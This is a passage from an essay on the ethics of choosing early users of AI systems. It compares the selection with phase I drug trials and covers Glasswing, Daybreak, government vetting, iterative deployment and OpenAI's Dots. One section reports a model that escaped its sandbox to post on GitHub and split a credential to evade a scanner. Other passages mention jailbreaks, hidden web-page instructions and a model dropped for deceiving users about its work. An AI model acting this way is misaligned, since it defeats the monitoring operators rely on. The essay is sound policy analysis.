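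As Heynemann and colleagues explain, Horng and Grady think the misconception is always an ethical problem, while the seriousness of a misestimate depends on its size and on the person. For example, badly underestimating the chance of nerve damage in the fingertips is a more serious error for a violinist than for most people. Some ethicists reject this division and treat misestimation as a kind of misconception.

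It is hard to measure how many patients misunderstand a trial's purpose. In a study published in 2021, researchers asked 98 patients in a phase I setting whether their trial mostly aimed to gain knowledge or to help them personally. They then asked what the patients took the question to mean, because someone who answers "to help me" may be describing a personal reason for joining. Only 12% definitely had the misconception that the trial mostly aimed to help them. The same group had earlier found a rate of 68% among similar patients, without the follow-up question. Another quarter of the patients in the 2021 study were unclear about what one or both questions meant, so 12% is better read as a minimum.

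Estimates of benefit have the same problem. In interviews with 45 patients in phase I or II cancer trials, the median expected chance of benefit ranged from 50% to 80%, depending on the wording. Those figures are several times the response rates in either cancer review. But all the patients cited hope or optimism when they explained their answers, and some thought positive thinking could itself improve their chances, so it would be a mistake to treat their answers as plain forecasts.

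In the Leiden review, 15 publications say that patients with advanced disease are more prone to the misconception. Three say that they are less prone, because people who have lived with an illness for years know more about it. Both views could be true of different patients. Investigators get confused too. Heynemann and colleagues describe an audit of requests to enrol ineligible patients in phase I trials at one American centre, where the most common reason given was to let the patient benefit.

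The misconception seems to respond to explanation. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, randomly assigned people to an ordinary consent procedure or to one that began with a video about how research differs from care. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, the video group averaged 26.4 and the others 30.9. The two groups were about equally willing to take part. The trials were hypothetical, though, and it may be harder to change the mind of a dying person who is offered a place in a real one.

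### Blind people as the first users of GPT-4's vision

In AI, the equivalent of the patient model is to give a new capability first to the people it could help most. A fairly clear example is Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, the model could interpret pictures, but Be My Eyes was the only partner to get that feature at first. Companies make a similar case when they offer new models early to those who defend computer networks, but these are mostly institutions.

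According to OpenAI's system card for the vision feature, a safety document from September 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool in the pilot between March and early August, and by September there were 16,000 testers. Testers found that it sometimes gave false answers that sounded completely confident, such as naming a dish that wasn't on a menu. Be My Eyes told them not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

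The argument from benefit is stronger here than in most phase I trials. The testers got a working tool, and nobody had to give some of them a useless or excessive dose to find the limits, so Kimmelman's objection mostly doesn't apply. They could also still call a human volunteer instead.

But the testers needed the tool for the same reason that they couldn't easily check it. A blind person may discover that it misread a menu only after ordering. This problem is likely to be common when developers choose early users by need. The person who would gain most from an AI lawyer can't afford a human one to check the contract again. In a drug trial, investigators use blood tests and examinations to detect what patients can't. An AI developer who starts with the neediest users has to arrange some other check, such as the volunteers at Be My Eyes, or keep the tool away from tasks where an unnoticed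 error could do serious harm.

### Chatbots for people without a therapist

Many more people use chatbots because they can't get a therapist or a doctor. No developer selected them for their need, and most use a product available to everybody. Still, they are somewhat like patients with no treatments left, and letting them use chatbots can be defended in the same way, because a mediocre chatbot may be better than nothing.

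Some evidence supports that defence. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. Among the 210 adults in the trial, symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more in those who used the chatbot than in those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a sensible comparison for people who would otherwise get no help, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of finally getting some attention. The researchers also watched for dangerous conversations, and people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot at home can't count on that supervision or on a system built for treatment. Someone in a crisis who has no therapist may also have nobody to notice that the chatbot's advice is bad, so "nothing to lose" is even less accurate here than it is for cancer patients.

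Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, apply the idea of therapeutic misconception to mental health chatbots. They worry that users will overestimate what a chatbot can do for them and underestimate its limits. They describe several possible causes, including misleading marketing, users' feeling that they have formed a relationship with the chatbot, and poor design that makes its help worse for some groups.

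Much of this is misestimation in Horng and Grady's sense. A user who thinks that a chatbot treats depression as well as a psychologist does may just be overestimating how effective it is. The stricter concept, therapeutic misconception, applies when the user is wrong about what the company is doing. Appelbaum measures it by asking whether people believe that a study fits treatment to their individual needs, that helping participants is the researcher's most important task, and that the study exists to give them the best treatment. A chatbot user could hold close equivalents of all three beliefs. If the company is comparing two versions of the chatbot on its users, or adjusting it to keep them talking longer, a user who assumes that somebody chose its behaviour for her good is making much the same mistake as the woman who decided that her medication wasn't assigned at random.

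The comparison fails because companies sell chatbots as useful. An honest phase I investigator tells patients that the study is not treatment, and a patient who believes otherwise has misunderstood. A company that advertises emotional support tells customers that its product will help them. Customers who believe this have accepted the company's claim, and the company should have evidence for it. A video on the difference between research and care wouldn't help them much, nor would small print saying that the chatbot is not a therapist if the advertisement suggests that it is. Names have caused a similar problem in medicine. In their review, Buedo and colleagues found eleven publications with the complaint that calling an experiment "gene therapy" confuses people who are deciding whether to join it.

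People who think a company designed and tested a product for their benefit are sometimes right. Be My Eyes built its tool for blind people, and OpenAI also learned from them before it offered the vision feature more widely. A tester who believed both things understood the arrangement correctly. Anyone who wants to know how common the misconception is among chatbot users should therefore find out the company's aims before deciding that users are wrong about them. They should also ask users what they took the question to mean, because the phase I estimate fell considerably when researchers did so.

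People who gain most from early access may also be hurt most when it ends. Woebot Health shut down its mental health chatbot in June 2025, and its users had to find help elsewhere. A developer who chooses early users because they have no alternative should tell them beforehand how long access will last and have somewhere to refer them when it ends.

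## The case for starting with vetted institutions

In 2026, the best-known early users were companies and public bodies that an AI developer had decided to trust. New models had become very good at finding flaws in software. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's code can help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it. Developers therefore looked for first users who would not misuse the model and who maintained software that many people rely on. They hoped these users could fix many of the flaws before attackers had a similar model.

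### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the company gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic thought such models could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The flaws Mythos Preview found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover early use, after which participants would pay.

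In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It didn't name them, but *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives fairly clear criteria for selection. Partners had to have code where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

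Anthropic set no end date. But on 9 June, only nine weeks after the launch, it released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class that blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. Glasswing members kept their special access. They could move up to the less restricted Mythos 5, and in October Anthropic began transferring them to one tier of a larger programme, to which other security professionals can apply.

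Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic withheld most details of the partners' findings because attackers could use them before people had installed the fixes.

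Its own scan of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, is easier to judge. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in that software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved that rating.

### Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which is open to some individuals as well as organisations. It mostly controls how readily a model helps with security work, not whether the applicant gets a model. In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, removes filters that can block legitimate requests. Daybreak Red is for authorised work that closely resembles an attack, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable.

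The levels differ greatly. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as asking for ways to bypass a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95.0%.

OpenAI judges applicants by their identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and whether they can strengthen security beyond their own organisation. Individuals can't apply for Red, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access to either Blue or Red. Membership has no fixed length, but OpenAI asks for more from members as its models improve. Blue is enough to get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but users need Red for the newer GPT-6.2 models and a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

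OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports results from 65 open-source projects. Researchers and models identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches (code repairs), of which maintainers accepted 458. These numbers measure different things from Glasswing's early repair figures, so the two aren't directly comparable, although OpenAI's look better. OpenAI's programme also paired the models with outside experts, who helped write and test the patches and may have mattered as much as the models did.

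### The GPT-5.6 preview

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the US government a part in choosing the first users of some AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government such a model up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and may work with the government to select those partners. The selection is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for it. The order's provisions may not be read as authority for a mandatory licence.

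Later that month the administration used a stronger power against Anthropic, barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic took both models offline days after releasing them. It brought them back online after weeks of negotiation.

OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. It gave the model to roughly 20 customers, which it did not name, according to ABC News. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the restriction to a government request and describes the customers as partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg, reported a stricter arrangement in which officials approved access customer by customer. Both descriptions could be true, but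 under the second, OpenAI could not have admitted a customer the government objected to.

OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend networks. The company accepted the preview as the surest way to a general release within weeks.

That release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes the release as a government decision. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, cites an Axios report that officials had given a "green light".

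OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards interfered with normal work, and 20 customers could probably tell it something about that in 13 days. The preview was much less useful as a head start on repairs, because in Anthropic's experience a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch.

### The trusted-partner list

The White House denies that it approves releases. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, republished by ChinaTechNews (2026), quotes an official who said in July that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But an anonymous source told CNBC that future early releases would need explicit government approval of each partner.

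The official statement fits the text of the executive order, which creates no duty to ask. But it is hard to reconcile with how companies behaved. OpenAI wanted an open launch and held it back at the government's request, after watching officials force a competitor's models off the market. A company in that position can legally refuse, but it has good reason to expect that refusing will harm its business.

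CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, and the Center for American Progress reports that the White House has refused to make it public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership of the partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't check whether the government chooses partners for their ability to protect others or for some other reason.

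Secrecy also helps large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) complains that the big developers have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. A coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish them. The plan may not favor large companies in every respect, because *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that it would spare those models from review. Still, a small developer can't know whether it is exempt without seeing the rules.

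The Center for American Progress goes further and calls the arrangement the equivalent of a licensing regime, which a president could use to reward friends and punish enemies. The comparison to licensing seems close to right for GPT-5.6. The point about friends and enemies is a warning about what could happen when officials make these decisions in secret, and the public record doesn't show that they chose any partner as a favour.

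### How much time defenders gained

The best argument for starting with vetted institutions is that early access gives defenders time to fix flaws. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. If the average serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, organisations could fix many of them in six months.

The early figures are less encouraging. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 patched out of 1,596 reported, which evidently includes less serious flaws. These numbers come from only six weeks after the launch, and Anthropic expected many more patches within the usual 90 days. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck, and some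 maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs.

Finding flaws faster than people can fix them may add to the danger for a while. Once a capable model is widely available, attackers can use it to search for flaws that remain unfixed. Early access helps defenders only if they finish the repairs before then, and much open-source software relies on a few volunteers to make those repairs.

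It's also unclear how much of the benefit requires an exclusive model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code. Mythos Preview finds subtler flaws, so early access to it probably still helped. But an organisation with a large backlog of known flaws may need programmers more than a better model.

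The case for a head start is stronger when a more dangerous model is close. OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, a few days after delaying a model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Giving defenders a somewhat weaker tool before Astra arrived seems sensible, even if they could not have fixed everything in time.

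### Whether restricted access stayed restricted

All of this assumes that the programme keeps out people who haven't been properly vetted, and at least one control has failed to do so. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected people from Daybreak Blue and asked some of them to apply again. It did not say how many people were involved or whether anyone had misused the access. The harm may have been small, because Daybreak Blue is the lower level of access and adds little help with the most dangerous requests.

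Safeguards on the public version can fail too. The Next Web connects the order against Anthropic's models to a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. If a jailbreak of Fable 5 exposed the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing members, restricting Mythos 5 would protect nobody. The severity of the reported jailbreak is disputed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed.

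Competitors can also make a restriction pointless by developing comparable models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. General performance isn't the same as skill at hacking, so this doesn't prove that attackers had an equivalent of Mythos. But the Glasswing partners' advantage was bound to be temporary, and rivals affected how long it lasted as much as Anthropic did.

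Meanwhile the companies have deliberately widened access. By late November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models with standard safeguards, while approved Red members could get fewer refusals. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws and suggested repairs, without instructing the model directly. A malicious customer could still scan stolen code, but can't simply ask the model to write an attack.

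### What early access is worth

Glasswing partners received access to Mythos Preview, which their competitors also wanted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. It also points out that selective access lets the developers control a dangerous capability and earn money from it.

Some of the chosen organisations sell security products. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists all three as Daybreak partners. They are well qualified, since they protect many customers and have experienced staff. They can also build the model into their products while smaller competitors wait for access. Excluding the most capable defenders because they might profit would be strange, but two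 programmes that choose many of the same companies can strengthen those companies' competitive position even if neither developer intends it.

Partners who value their place may also hesitate to criticise the developer. The proposal for a neutral staged release board rested partly on this worry. The Daybreak announcement quotes executives from Accenture, Cisco and Cloudflare praising a product that their companies are helping to sell. Companies don't usually print complaints in their announcements, so outsiders can learn very little from such praise, but it isn't evidence that anyone concealed a problem.

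Security researchers with early access told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate requests. It completed 57.3% of the requests in the test of advanced security work, and OpenAI trained the model's successor to refuse less. This supports the claim that accountable, expert users report faults and that developers act on them. However, the researchers were asking for a more useful tool. A partner has less to gain from reporting that the model is too willing to help, or that a colleague has misused it, because the developer might respond by tightening everyone's access. Developers therefore need their own monitoring to catch faults that partners may not report.

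### Fair selection when a place is a privilege

In a phase I trial, investigators screen subjects largely to protect them from the drug. Anthropic and OpenAI screen organisations mainly to protect other people from the organisations, which might misuse the model or let it escape. (Harm to outsiders raises wider questions about who should answer for it.)

For most applicants, a place in Glasswing is a privilege, though it comes with some work. Partners spend staff time on testing, and OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, including from the model's own misbehaviour. It advises customers to keep these models away from sensitive systems and the open internet. Still, some applicants have spent two months lobbying for a place, which nobody does for a trial of an untested drug at a dose too low to help.

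This changes what fair subject selection requires. Emanuel and colleagues warn investigators against choosing subjects for their vulnerability or their privilege. A large bank doesn't need much protection from exploitation, so the warning about privilege matters more here. MacKay and Saylor distinguish four principles, two of which conflict in this case. Fair opportunity is a reason to open the programme to more applicants, while fair distribution of risks to third parties is a reason to keep it small. When the danger to outsiders is serious, it seems right to give more weight to the distribution of risks. An organisation that can't secure the model has no good claim to access, however much it would benefit.

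Anthropic's preference for partners whose failure would affect many people is also defensible, because the benefits reach people outside Glasswing. A pill helps the person who takes it, but when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer. The criterion's weakness is that a small hospital's failure will never affect 100 million people, yet the hospital may run old or unusual software that no large partner maintains. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that federal agencies should help to get security tools. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for defenders such as local governments and community banks. Services that deliver finished repairs could help these organisations most, because their users need neither the expertise to run a dangerous model nor the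 security to guard one.

Open-source maintainers who never applied for anything may have the worst deal. Other organisations' access created work for them, and many are volunteers. Fair burden sharing suggests that those who gain from the searches should help pay for the repairs. Anthropic initially donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its model. It later added $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits can help maintainers write patches, but they don't pay for the hours spent checking them.

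Rejected applicants also deserve a better procedure. OpenAI's support staff can't tell people why they failed verification, and the company allows no appeal. OpenAI has some excuse for withholding the reasons, since a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how to pass next time. But it could let a second reviewer reconsider a decision without revealing how its identity checks work. The White House has less excuse for not publishing its general criteria for trusted partners, because they would give attackers little help.

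An ethics committee gets much of its authority from having no stake in the study. Both selectors in these programmes have a stake, since a developer wants customers and an administration has political friends and enemies. A government's technical experts may not be independent of its politicians either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, nominally an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this kind of work. Such a body could use the companies' knowledge of security without letting them decide alone which of their customers should get a head start.

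## The case for early release to the general public

An independent body that chose the first users would still have to turn most applicants away. Some people think that for most AI systems nobody should choose the first users, and that ordinary people should get new systems early and often. OpenAI, the best-known advocate of this view, calls it iterative deployment. The company releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one.

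### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, explains that the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can only practise for the jump, so OpenAI treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system", and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

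OpenAI gave three purposes for releasing systems this way: to understand safety and misuse better, to "give society time to adapt", and to give people the benefits of AI. It also said it might limit a model to trusted users if the risks outweighed the benefits, as it later did with its security models.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought OpenAI's 2025 statement tipped it towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint about the history seems right, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and learned from each, which is iterative deployment by any ordinary definition. The bigger change is in the burden of proof. In 2019 OpenAI held the larger models back while it looked for signs of misuse, whereas the 2025 statement makes release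 the default. A drug company, by contrast, has to justify giving its product to more people.

OpenAI's later account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), still recommends iterative deployment. But the deployment it describes took place inside the company, with limited access and close monitoring. So by July 2026, "iterative deployment" covered something much closer to a small first trial than to a public launch.

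### What tests miss

One argument for early release is that laboratory tests can't anticipate everything people will do with a system. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) distinguish what a system can do from how people interact with it and how it affects society. A test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but whether those errors deceive anyone depends partly on who is using it and whether the product labels its output clearly. Whether they damage public knowledge depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. Researchers can recruit a few hundred users to study how people interact with a system, but they would struggle to observe its effects on a whole society before release.

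OpenAI's July account gives examples of what its own tests missed when the company was trying out a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one experiment, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier between it and outside systems, and then posted the results on the public site GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran.

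OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence isn't. It then restored limited access. The company concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." This episode is good evidence for trying systems in real use, but much weaker evidence for early public release, because OpenAI found these failures without involving the public.

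### Time to adapt, and a share in the benefits

Another argument is that society copes better with many small changes than with one large one. People can't easily prepare for a technology they have never used. Society has already begun to adapt to personal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Resy, a restaurant booking service, had warned it would delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Resy would probably have written that rule later if agents had existed only in a laboratory.

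But frequent releases give people less time with each one. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model for all users in May 2026, it let paying users keep the old one for three months. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone or memory can cause a backlash. If a society needs time to prepare, it might do better to see demonstrations and test results for a new capability some months before anyone can buy it. The argument from adaptation therefore supports informing the public early more strongly than it supports giving the public early access.

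The argument from fairness is about access itself. OpenAI predicted in a 2025 statement that access to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, "will determine economic success". If so, leaving people out would be worse than making them wait for most drugs, because a competitor's better AI might put me at a disadvantage in a way that a neighbour's new blood pressure pill doesn't. OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview rested partly on this argument.

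The risk that early access will create a permanent elite depends mostly on how long the restriction lasts. A 13-day preview is unlikely to create one, but a partner programme with no end date might. The risk is also an argument against high prices. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), only one of its Pro plans includes the fastest version of GPT-6 Astra, and it costs $500 a month.

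### Diversity from the start

Testing with a selected first group can also miss harm to everyone else. If the first users are all confident with technology, a developer may expand access to a product that works for them but fails for people who can't tell when it has made a mistake.

A similar argument in medicine supports including varied subjects from the first trial. Van Kempen and colleagues found eight publications arguing that researchers would learn more from diverse groups about how a treatment affects each kind of patient. For example, older volunteers' bodies work differently from those of younger ones. Three publications argue that the results would also apply more widely. Seven argue that risks and benefits should be spread fairly among the people who may eventually use the treatment, and one argues that diverse groups could reduce recruitment based on privilege.

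The review found no reasons against including diverse groups, partly because of how the reviewers sorted the literature. They put objections to including children, pregnant women or people with psychiatric conditions under "vulnerable populations", a category with 23 reasons for exclusion. Authors seem to agree about diversity in general but disagree about particular groups.

Diversity also isn't the same as size. Investigators could recruit 40 people of different ages and backgrounds for a phase I trial. If they wanted to compare eight groups, though, they would have only five people in each, too few to learn much about any of them. So the argument does favor larger studies. It doesn't obviously favor opening the doors to everyone, because a few thousand users whom a developer had recruited for their variety might reveal more than a million who came because they were keen. (Who actually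 turns up first is a question for data.)

### How fast exposure grows

Large AI products reach people far faster than drugs do. By the US Food and Drug Administration's usual estimates, phase I takes several months, phase II several months to two years, and phase III one to four years. A drug that passes all three may have reached only a few thousand people. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch in November 2022. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

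The comparison with drug trials makes software companies look more reckless than they are. Drug trials are slow partly because patients are hard to recruit, diseases take time to respond, and phases II and III have to show that the drug works. A developer may spot a software fault within hours. But some possible harms of AI, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, could take as long to appear as a drug's side effects.

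As a release grows, the developer also learns less from each additional user. Suppose an agent has a fault that empties the bank account of one user in 10,000. Among 30,000 users, there is a 95% chance that at least one will lose their money, and on average three will. Among 10 million users, about 1,000 will. If the developer is watching properly, the first few cases reveal the fault and most of the others add little. Finding very rare faults does take a very large group, which supports wide release, but a developer can reach that size in stages and stop when something goes wrong.

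A hosted AI system is easier to stop than a drug because the company can switch it off for everybody, but the company can't undo what the system has already done. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised post on GitHub, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it. That leak was harmless, perhaps even useful. But according to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email.

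### Dots and the small-step reply

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that each new model is only slightly better than the last, so a wide release adds little risk. This is often true, but not when a release gives a system a new power, because a small improvement in the model can then come with a large change in what it can do to its users.

OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, on 29 September 2026. A dot keeps working between conversations and has its own computer in the cloud. It can send emails or make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects. It ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The launch was therefore not a step up in the model, but it was a big step for a user who had only ever asked ChatGPT questions.

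Dots had predecessors, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which could already carry out tasks in a web browser in July 2025. But the *ChatGPT agent System Card* listed "broader user reach" among the new risks that called for extra safeguards. OpenAI was treating the number of users as a risk in itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deployment simply aids safety.

GPT-6 Astra was also more than a small step in at least one respect, since its hacking abilities had delayed its release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI offered it first to organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to give it to paying subscribers within days, while holding back its strongest hacking abilities.

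OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots' safeguards, which include rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. On 2 December, however, OpenAI both extended dots to subscribers paying $20 a month and let dots sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. Unless OpenAI had tried the new feature privately, it could have learned little from earlier subscribers about how saved passwords would work in practice. A more cautious plan would have widened the audience or added the feature, then waited before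 doing the other.

### What a subscription price selects

At launch, Dots was available to adults with a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, and to some business customers. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that selected $20 subscribers tested it in November, before the general opening in December. The rollout took about nine weeks.

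Price was partly a way to ration computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that Dots needed a lot of it, and that a limited start would also help the company and its users learn how people use Dots. When OpenAI expanded access, it cited greater efficiency. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company called Pro users "really eager early adopters" who had helped to make Dots more reliable. They may well have helped, but OpenAI didn't cite any safety result it needed before lowering the price. It also releases fairly harmless features, such as a tool for making slides, to higher-paying customers first, so this way of releasing products seems to be mainly a commercial habit.

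Choosing first subjects by price has odd effects. A person who can spend $100 a month on software can probably absorb an unwanted purchase, but may also have more money in the accounts a dot can reach. Price also doesn't show whether someone understands the risks. A wealthy retiree who trusts every message on the screen can get access, while a computer science student who would have noticed the fault can't afford it. The fee won't stop a fraudster who expects to earn it back.

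Customers who pay for access also want their money's worth, which gives them a reason to connect more accounts and hand over more tasks. OpenAI encouraged this by not counting the use of Dots against subscribers' allowances for the first month. Heavy use produces more information, but it came when the company knew least about the product, whereas the first subjects in a drug trial get the lowest dose.

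Selecting early users by price has some advantages over using a secret list. Everyone can see the rule, and a subscriber doesn't need a developer's or an official's favour. It also reverses the pattern in American phase I trials, where poor people take most of the early risk. With Dots, richer people took the first risks and poorer people got a product that others had tried. That is fair to the poor only if the developer uses the interval to find and fix faults, because otherwise they just get the benefits later.

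Competition can shorten the interval. OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse, which is free to use. The timing doesn't prove that Meta hurried OpenAI, and products like these take months to build. Commercial pressure also doesn't always lead a company to release a model. The day before Dots launched, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about its work, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). But dropping a model with a known fault is easier to justify to investors than delaying a product to look for unknown faults, especially when a rival is signing up millions of people.

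Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland had to wait until December for access, which Ortiz attributes to the time needed for regulatory approval. Supporters of early access would count those nine weeks as a loss, but some phase I volunteers would have envied the Europeans because other people had used the system first.

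## Whether a release is an experiment that needs consent

Subscribers to Dots chose and paid for a product, but OpenAI also wanted to learn from how they used it. A university that gave an untried agent to a few hundred people for the same reason would normally need an ethics committee's approval and each person's consent. Some critics conclude that AI companies are experimenting on the public without permission. But most releases don't legally count as research in the United States, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they are.

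### What American law counts as research

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on human subjects, covers work that meets two conditions. The work must be a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 46.102 Definitions*, 2014). According to UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*, the investigator must also either obtain information about a living person by interacting with or intervening on that person, or use private information that identifies someone.

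The rule is mainly a condition on federal money, which researchers can't spend on a study of human subjects that breaks it (Health Information & the Law). Other funders and scientific journals then began to require ethics approval too (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025, *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*). Academics therefore find the requirement hard to avoid, but a company that pays for its own work can usually avoid it.

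A company can also say that it only wants to improve its product, not to produce general knowledge, though a company without federal funding seldom needs this defence. The defence is weaker for AI than for most software, because a developer that trains its next model on users' conversations, or publishes findings about how people rely on chatbots, learns things that apply well beyond the current product.

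A psychologist who wants ten people to fill in a questionnaire has to ask a board whether the study needs review, but a company can give an AI agent access to millions of people's email without asking one. Drug companies don't have that freedom. The Food and Drug Administration's definition of research, which Marshall University lists alongside the Common Rule's, covers any experiment that involves a test article, such as a new drug, and a human subject, regardless of who funds it or what they hope to learn. American law has no general equivalent for AI.

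### Facebook's feeds and Koko's counsellors

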